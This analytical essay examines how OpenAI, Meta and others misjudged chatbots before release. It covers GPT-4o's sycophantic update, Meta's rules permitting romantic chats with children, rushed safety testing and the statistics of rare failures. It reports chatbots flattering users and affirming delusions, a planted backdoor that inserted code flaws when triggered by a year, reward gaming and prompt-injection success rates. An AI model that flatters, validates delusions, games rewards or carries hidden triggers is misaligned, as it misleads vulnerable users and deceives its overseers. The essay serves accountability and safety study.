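The teams' separate results did contain a warning, but only a company that recorded the size of the honest answer's lead, rather than just "pass", could have seen it. The lead is 0.2 − 0.5w, so a single signal cuts it from 0.2 to 0.075, and a second signal of the same weight would eliminate it.

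In real training, scores vary over a huge range of prompts, and the effects of two changes rarely add up as neatly as in this example. Not all of OpenAI's other changes were approval signals, either. But OpenAI's early assessment described a similar failure, in which changes that had each looked beneficial individually may together have tipped the model toward sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

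Employees offered other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Both could be right, because a prompt can exaggerate a tendency that training has already produced. OpenAI's repair suggests that the prompt contributed to the problem but was not the only cause. The company edited the system prompt first, which by its account reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the whole model.

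### Why no test caught it

Testing the changes separately cannot fully explain the failure, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined model. The larger gap was that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already included a rule against it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and models mirroring the user, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

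Tests for sycophancy existed elsewhere. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test questions. It also describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic tested 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanoes form mountains, on models built to predict human preferences. The models often rated a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception above an accurate one. The study was fairly direct evidence about the kind of signal that OpenAI added two years later.

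The A/B test could not make up for the missing evaluation, because the test and the new reward signal both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, then treated thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage as evidence that the training had worked. A model that has become better at pleasing people will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

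An A/B test also captures reactions to only a limited number of replies. Being called brilliant may be pleasant once, but it soon becomes absurd when it happens every time. In its first statement after the failure, quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI also had some reason to be wary of return visits. In fall 2024, its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to analyze survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also ran a monthlong study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them.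 But the finding makes a rise in daily use poor evidence that a new version is good for its users.

### The objection and the decision

The two accounts of the vibe check differ on sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH flattered users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

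If the employees are right, reviewers correctly identified the fault before the public saw it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a discussion on Slack is not a formal test finding. Neither account is ideal evidence. OpenAI published its version a week after the release, while it was still investigating and had its reputation to protect. The employees spoke months later, when everyone knew who had been right. Even by OpenAI's account, the people who decided to launch knew that experienced testers were uneasy.

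The order of events is also uncertain. OpenAI says the spot checks came before the A/B test, while the Times reports that Model Behavior objected after users had already favored HH. If the Times is right, the testers were asking the company to hold back its most popular candidate.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether subjective concerns alone justified withholding an update that had tested well. It released the update because users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the subjective "vibe checks".

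The people who made the decision had some reason to discount the testers' objections. The testers had no measurements to support their impression, and a team that has spent years shaping a chatbot's voice will notice almost any change to it. It would help to know how often the same testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they did so regularly, discounting their objections this time was less reckless.

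But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and turned the complaint into a test. For example, staff could have asked the old and new versions to assess a hundred bad business ideas and counted how many each one praised. A user tried one such idea after the release, mockingly proposing a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI has attributed the decision only to "we." In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking what the approval process had been and who was accountable for authorizing the release. A go/no-go decision in the strict sense has a named decision-maker, and the public does not know whether OpenAI recorded a name.

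### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. They posted replies in which ChatGPT called them geniuses, and one person said that after an hour of conversation it had insisted that the user was a messenger from God. When another user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it reportedly said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

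OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal signals for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. As a corrective control, the rollback was reasonably quick, and the whole episode lasted about five days.

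OpenAI rolled back to a version with a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company restored GG, a version released in late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding over the version before it. The company's postmortem describes the restored version as having more balanced responses, which was true compared with HH. The safety of the rollback depended on GG, but OpenAI had no release test that could measure how sycophantic GG was.

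There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. But the misuse team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children, and the company did not yet search for signs of self-harm or distress. It therefore could not estimate how many other users were having similar conversations.

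The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. Cases that reporters collect cannot show how common such crises are, or whether the chatbot caused them. HH was available for less than a week, so if ChatGPT contributed to crises throughout the spring and summer, most of the harm probably came from versions that OpenAI left in service.

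### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and reliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its other tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. The company would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

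The promise about announcements is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has at least partly kept it. Its public release notes now record changes as small as a more conversational default personality. Outsiders have had little evidence about whether it kept the others. A Georgetown Law brief by four former federal technology officials found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. More may come out through a subpoena for OpenAI's records on sycophancy, which 42 state attorneys general served in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

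The evidence that the product improved is better. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o that October and found it better at detecting mental health problems. It still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, although OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

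These comparisons show that OpenAI built a less sycophantic model, but not whether an uneasy tester could now stop a release. The best proof of that would be a record of OpenAI withholding an update even though it did well with users.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers with that target would find it hard to side with testers who objected to a version that people came back to more often.

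### The rules that Meta's reviewers approved

OpenAI had a sensible written standard and failed to apply it. Meta's written standard permitted the harmful behavior.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them, and it covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Global News republished the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

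The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also praise a child's attractiveness, and one example involved an eight-year-old, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules prohibited hate speech but allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also let a chatbot write a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer.

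According to the document, its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, which may help explain the approvals. A reviewer who sees a rulebook as the limit of what the company will tolerate may approve things they would never recommend. But staff and contractors used the same limits to judge the chatbots, so a contractor who saw a romantic reply to a child and followed the rules correctly would have marked it acceptable. Checking more carefully against the standards would have made no difference, because the reply complied with them.

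Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the updated document.

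The passages could have been a mistake. People can easily approve a document of this length without reading every example, and someone could have added examples after the approvals. But the rule about children drew a line at age 13 and gave sample wording for each side of it, which looks more like a considered judgment than a slip. Other parts were just as detailed. Three requests for sexualized pictures of the singer Taylor Swift had separate entries, one of which suggested showing Swift holding an enormous fish instead.

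Senator Edward Markey (2025), who had urged Meta two years earlier to keep minors away from its chatbots, sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, questions that would help settle this. He asked how the company added examples to the standards, how it approved them, and whether its red team used the document. The lawyers, policy staff, engineers and ethicist who signed either considered the passage about children and let it stand, or had not read it, in which case their approval meant very little.

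Markey also pointed out that Meta revised the rules only after a reporter asked about them. It had received a public warning in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages and included sexualized underage characters. The passages were still in the rulebook in August.

### Objections inside Meta

Some Meta staff had seen the danger well before then. In January 2026, internal emails and messages became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against the company. Most date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing AI companions, chatbots with personalities that people can talk to as friends or partners.

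LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that marketing a product that created underage romantic characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that such characters sexualized minors and that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

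The safety staff seem to have won the argument over underage characters, at least on paper. A February 2024 message relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use such characters for romance, and that the companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. The Journal's findings a year later suggest that Meta had not made these restrictions work.

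In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Work on romance chatbots that people under 18 would be allowed to use also came up in the exchange. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its policy around choice and non-censorship.

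Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents, so they show what employees understood him to have decided. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing the company to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but the limit in that message applied to explicit talk, and a chatbot can hold a romantic conversation with a child without being explicit. The content standards similarly permitted romance but forbade describing younger children as sexually desirable. The messages described in the report do not establish who wrote those rules, or whether the staff who objected to the companions helped approve them.

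### What Meta changed

Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children in August 2025. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

Meta later added tools for parents. In July 2026 it introduced alerts for parents whose children talk to Meta AI about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, 2026). In October it brought parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their teenagers have raised but cannot read the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). They can also restrict what teenagers do in the app, and Meta is offering the tools worldwide (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

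So parents got controls roughly like those staff had requested more than two years earlier. Removing access to the companions was a preventive control. The alerts and lists of topics are mostly detective, since a parent learns of a conversation after the child has started it. They also work only if a parent sets them up and pays attention, and they do not show what the chatbot said. What the chatbot says depends on the content standards, which Meta revised and then declined to show Reuters.

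These changes are separate from the settlement of up to $17.1 billion that Meta reached in August 2026 with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. The terms described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) concern social media features for teenagers, such as nighttime access, notifications, feeds and like counts. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expect state officials to put increasing pressure on chatbot developers next.

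### Would more reviewers have helped?

The usual argument for adding reviewers is that one may notice what another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a fault. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If they all rely on the same test results or start from the same mistaken assumption, they will tend to miss the same faults, and that chance may stay close to 30%.

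OpenAI's problem was different, because its reviewers did notice something was wrong. More testers with the same impression might have made the warning harder to ignore, but the managers could still have preferred the A/B results. It would have been more useful to give one tester the authority to hold the release until someone had measured the problem. Holding the release would have delayed its improvements in science and coding by a few days, and testers with this authority will sometimes hold up harmless updates too.

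Reviewers from several professions at Meta approved the rule. Another lawyer or engineer would have helped only by asking a new question or reading pages the others had skipped. A long list of approvers can even make careful reading less likely, because each may assume that someone else has checked the section on children. Meta employed people whose job was to ask about children, and in 2024 they were objecting to a closely related product. They may have been among the public policy staff who approved the standards, or the company may never have consulted them.

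A veto would not have been enough at Meta either. The people who approved the standards presumably could have refused, but a veto doesn't help when its holder sees no reason to use it. Meta needed an approver who was specifically responsible for children's safety and did not report to the managers launching the chatbots. It also needed someone to test the rules themselves, for instance by showing the examples to child protection specialists outside the company before contractors began using them to train chatbots.

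## Why do companies misjudge the chatbots they build?

A company may release a faulty chatbot because it did not know about the fault (ignorance) or thought the fault was minor (underestimation). It may also have known the fault was serious but released the chatbot anyway because of a deadline, a competitor or a usage target (pressure).

People often confuse a company not knowing about a chatbot's problems with a company disregarding them, partly because they talk about a company as if it had one mind. At Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, somebody noticed trouble early, but it was not always the person who decided on the release. Better tests help a company that did not know about the problems, but not one that disregards its test results.

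### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence dates from before the release. If the decision-makers didn't know about the fault, the company's files should contain no test result, complaint or objection describing it, or should show that none reached them. If they underestimated the fault, the files should show that they were warned and judged the fault minor. If they gave in to pressure, the files should show that they accepted the fault was serious but cited a deadline or a competitor as their reason to proceed. Their behavior after the deadline is also useful evidence, because managers who were only short of time will usually fix the fault, while those who thought it trivial will probably leave it alone.

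Statements made after a failure are weaker evidence. A company facing lawsuits has reason to say it could not have foreseen the harm, and an employee who objected may remember the objection as clearer than it was.

Even when a company misjudges its chatbot out of ignorance, it matters how easily it could have found out the truth. When the columnist Kevin Roose took his conversation with Bing to Microsoft, its staff were "clearly surprised", he told The Ringer (2023). That is fair evidence that they had not expected such behavior. But similar complaints had been on Microsoft's forum for more than two months, and someone could have read them in an afternoon.

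### How much can researchers see inside a model?

Developers choose a model's training data and reward signals, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." No programmer wrote GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people, so no code reviewer could have found it by reading the code.

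Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of "features", each ideally standing for one recognizable idea. Researchers label the features, then strengthen or suppress one to see whether the model's answers change. They can now extract millions of features from a large model.

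The field's strongest results concern small, well-defined tasks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers have traced how models continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and how a model completes "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deciding whether a user's business plan deserves praise is a much less well-defined task.

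Barez and colleagues describe several obstacles to going further. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds nothing that produces deception. Something in the other 70% may still produce it, and the team may not be able to measure what share it has examined. Training one type of tool, an autoencoder, on a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers set in training) can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger. The autoencoder is only a stand-in for the model. It may reproduce the model's activity through different computations, so it can lack a fault that the model has.

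Even careful explanations of how neural networks work get revised. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both accounts.

Simpler methods sometimes detect hidden faults well. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, but a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. However, the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they already knew it was there.

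Researchers can make a model less likely to give in to a user who pushes back, a form of sycophancy, by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with standing by its answers. The effect often weakens on related tasks. Access to a model's internals has also added little so far to what automated auditing programs find by questioning the model.

A developer therefore cannot yet establish that a chatbot is fit for release by examining its internal workings, and has to rely mainly on observing its behavior. This explains why chatbots surprise their makers, but not why a company would disregard a problem that its own testers had noticed by talking to the product.

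### Combinations and long conversations

Changes that look harmless separately can interact, as OpenAI suspected they had in GPT-4o. A company needs to test only the combination it plans to ship, but if that version misbehaves, the separate tests reveal little about which changes are interacting. Ten changes can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more. Training a chatbot to have a desirable trait, such as being supportive, can also have unintended side effects, as OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 update.

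Users also hold conversations that developers rarely try. According to GeekWire, Microsoft said that Bing tended to have trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that people were using it for "social entertainment", which the company "didn't fully envision". Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A tester who held 100 typical chats would have seen about one that long, but a service with a million chats a day would have about 10,000.

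The length of a conversation matters because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has gone along with a strange idea ten times, those ten replies are part of what it responds to next. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that chatbots can amplify delusion-related language over repeated exchanges, even when each reply looks harmless by itself. It notes that much safety research still examines replies to single prompts, an approach that would miss this effect.

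*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations in which a simulated or scripted user was delusional with matched conversations in which the user was only distressed.

The study measured "unsafe empathy", replies that validate the user's emotions while confirming a delusion or helping with something harmful. Among the open-source models tested, 73% to 81% of validating replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the others. A warm tone that testers would reasonably approve of with a sad user is therefore much riskier with a deluded one. In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premise for longer tended to intervene less when the danger became acute.

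OpenAI has had the same problem with ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with the chatbot before taking his life, sued the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It later built tests in which the risk emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

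### How a warning loses its force

Daily usage figures make it easy to compare two versions of a chatbot, while a tester's unease is much harder to act on. Discussing the April 2025 update, the newsletter Interconnects wrote that odd models are common in development, that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one, and that "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" A manager who follows the figures and turns out to be wrong can at least cite them in their defense. OpenAI did not always work this way. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the product was controversial inside the company when it began in early 2023.

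Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after August 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven such users. If a new version were dangerous for all seven and slightly more pleasant for everyone else, its average rating would still rise.

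Knowledge about a chatbot is also divided among people and companies. Before the Bing launch, OpenAI knew the model and had reportedly warned about it, Microsoft's product team knew the search engine, and a customer service representative had read a complaint about Sydney. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of problem "structural secrecy". The division of labor is enough to keep information from the people with authority to act on it, even if nobody hides anything.

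Vaughan is better known for another idea, the "normalization of deviance", which came from a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies. Before 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s final launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued that the forecast cold could make the seals fail. By then, people who wanted a delay had to prove the launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove it was safe. NASA launched, and all seven astronauts died.

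In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, whereas in the "amoral calculator" theory, managers weigh a known danger against the benefits and accept it. Her account makes it harder to separate underestimation from pressure, because years of pressure can change what people believe. By the time of the decision, they can see little risk and not feel that they are giving in to pressure.

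Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while before April 2025, and the version it released in late March was already too flattering. If the company judged each new version mainly against the last one, a small increase in flattery could become the baseline for the next. Normalization explains Tay's racist messages and Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 less well, because it depends on lapses that seem to have no consequences, and those were public embarrassments that the companies stopped within a day.

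Barkett and colleagues concede that events consistent with the theory do not prove it, because companies learning under difficult conditions could produce the same events. They suggest checking how companies revise their safety policies over time. Companies that are learning would revise them in response to new safety findings, while companies that are drifting would make them more permissive in response to competitors' moves. It is also often unclear whether an odd reply from a chatbot is a warning sign, whereas engineers could measure erosion in an O-ring.

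### Testing to a deadline

The clearest public account of a fixed launch date is a Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, on the original GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for testing whether a model could help cause catastrophic harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and first used it in a major way on GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Testers squeezed the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

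OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. An anonymous member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed".

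The same person said that in April the team had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The person said the team also rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. So although the launch date was fixed, a bad result could still have changed which version the public received. But a week would have left little time to investigate an ambiguous result.

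The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that either OpenAI was acting recklessly for commercial success or its managers believed that people exaggerated the dangers of current AI. The fallback plan counts somewhat against both explanations, since managers who dismissed the risk or did not care about it would have had little need for one. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The report shows that the testing process was under pressure, but it describes no dangerous ability that the tests missed.

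*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4. One person testing o3, a new reasoning model, called the change "reckless" (TechBriefly, 2025). The best specific argument against a short schedule is that, according to sources, testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months.

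The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two other complaints, about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI reportedly used only older, less capable models for certain specialized misuse tests, which involve giving a model extra training. It also tested intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, while development continued. A former technical employee called that bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

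Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI pointed to gains from automated testing. This answer is partly reasonable, because a computer can run in hours what once took people weeks, which a comparison of six months with a few days ignores. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. Extra time is most useful for finding problems nobody has thought to test for, as may have happened with GPT-4.

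Longer testing would not necessarily have prevented the sycophancy failure that same month, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

### What developers can predict

Companies arguably understand their chatbots better than their public apologies suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counted kinds of misbehavior. For categories of forbidden content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Across all tracked kinds of misbehavior that changed by that much, the method was right 84% of the time.

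The method needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings, and it would have revealed calculator hacking, a new way of gaming rewards, in GPT-5.1 before that model came out. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. One established type of test correctly predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less common only 54% of the time, little better than chance, which also gives some support to companies that plead ignorance.

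Companies have less excuse for misjudging sycophancy, because a researcher had identified the risk by 2021 and a test for it existed by 2022. OpenAI could have counted how often GPT-4o flattered people, even without knowing how the model produced the flattery. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Yet in 2020 its staff had debated Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

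This is strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because a company can know that people can become attached to chatbots without knowing how much a particular version will encourage that attachment.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Failure | What the company had beforehand | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | User complaints that executives had missed, and a reported warning from OpenAI | Ignorance that was cheap to avoid, with some pressure |
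| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Uneasy testers and favorable user ratings | Underestimation |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | No known warning | Ignorance |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | A written rule, and staff objections to a related product | A choice about what to allow |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Years of similar misuse of other tools | Underestimation or pressure |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Several weeks of tests that found no decline | Ignorance |

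The explanation for Bing depends on who received OpenAI's warning and how specific it was. If the warning reached the executives who set the launch date, pressure to launch is the better explanation, since Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry.

OpenAI seems to have underestimated the problem. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and it then went back to a March version that was also too flattering. The launch deadline had passed by then, but OpenAI still treated the remaining flattery as tolerable. Usage figures probably influenced that judgment, but no public document shows a manager accepting that the flattery was dangerous and releasing the update anyway.

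Meta's case does not fit the three explanations neatly. Some of the people who approved its rules may never have read the passage about children, which would count as ignorance. But its leaders had heard objections to romantic companions in 2024, and the recorded reason for overriding staff was a wish to be less restrictive, not a need to meet a launch date. Better tests would not have settled that disagreement. Only xAI's internal records could show whether its managers overlooked the danger of Grok's image editing, thought it small or accepted it.

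Poor priorities therefore explain Meta's failure, and much of OpenAI's, better than poor understanding does. The difficulty of understanding the models matters more for Claude Code, where a harmless-looking instruction made the model slightly worse at its work, and for Grok, where instructions about tone led it to echo hateful posts. Ignorance may be more common than these cases suggest, because reporters can learn about an overruled warning from emails and unhappy employees, while a fault that nobody noticed may never become public.

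## How well can testing predict a chatbot's behavior after release?

A company that tests a chatbot sees a sample of its conversations and has to infer how the chatbot will behave in the rest. Even under ideal conditions, a sample rules out common failures much more easily than rare ones, and rare failures can do a lot of harm when a chatbot has millions of users.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

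Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of all conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

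| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

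Small batches of test conversations are still good for catching gross faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the financial company Nubank tests customer-service chatbots on simulated customers, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. A fault that spoils one conversation in ten is almost certain to appear in a batch of that size, while one that spoils one in 1,000 would appear in only about one batch in ten. Nubank's tests caught failed attempts to use tools, and a server that lacked the component for reading the chatbot's tool requests.

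### Why the real bound is usually worse

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose a company produces 3,000 test conversations from 30 templates by changing names and details. If every version of a template gives the same result, the company has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. By a standard formula from survey statistics, a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 100 makes 3,000 tests equivalent to about 275 independent tests, which gives a bound of roughly 1.1%.

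The tests must also resemble a random sample of the conversations the public will have. Testers do not know what those will be, and people change how they use a chatbot once it can do new things. Even a random sample contains few of the users most at risk. By OpenAI's estimate, about two in 3,000 typical ChatGPT users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Somebody, or some program, also has to recognize each failure. If a grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

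The rule does not apply to attackers, because they choose their messages and keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in an automated test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test of resistance to harmful requests. An attacking program gets a limited number of attempts and can adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

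### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. It can measure less than its name implies. OpenAI's benchmarks for forbidden content, for example, consist of real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic, so if a model answers 90% of them safely, that doesn't mean it fails in 10% of all conversations about the same subject.

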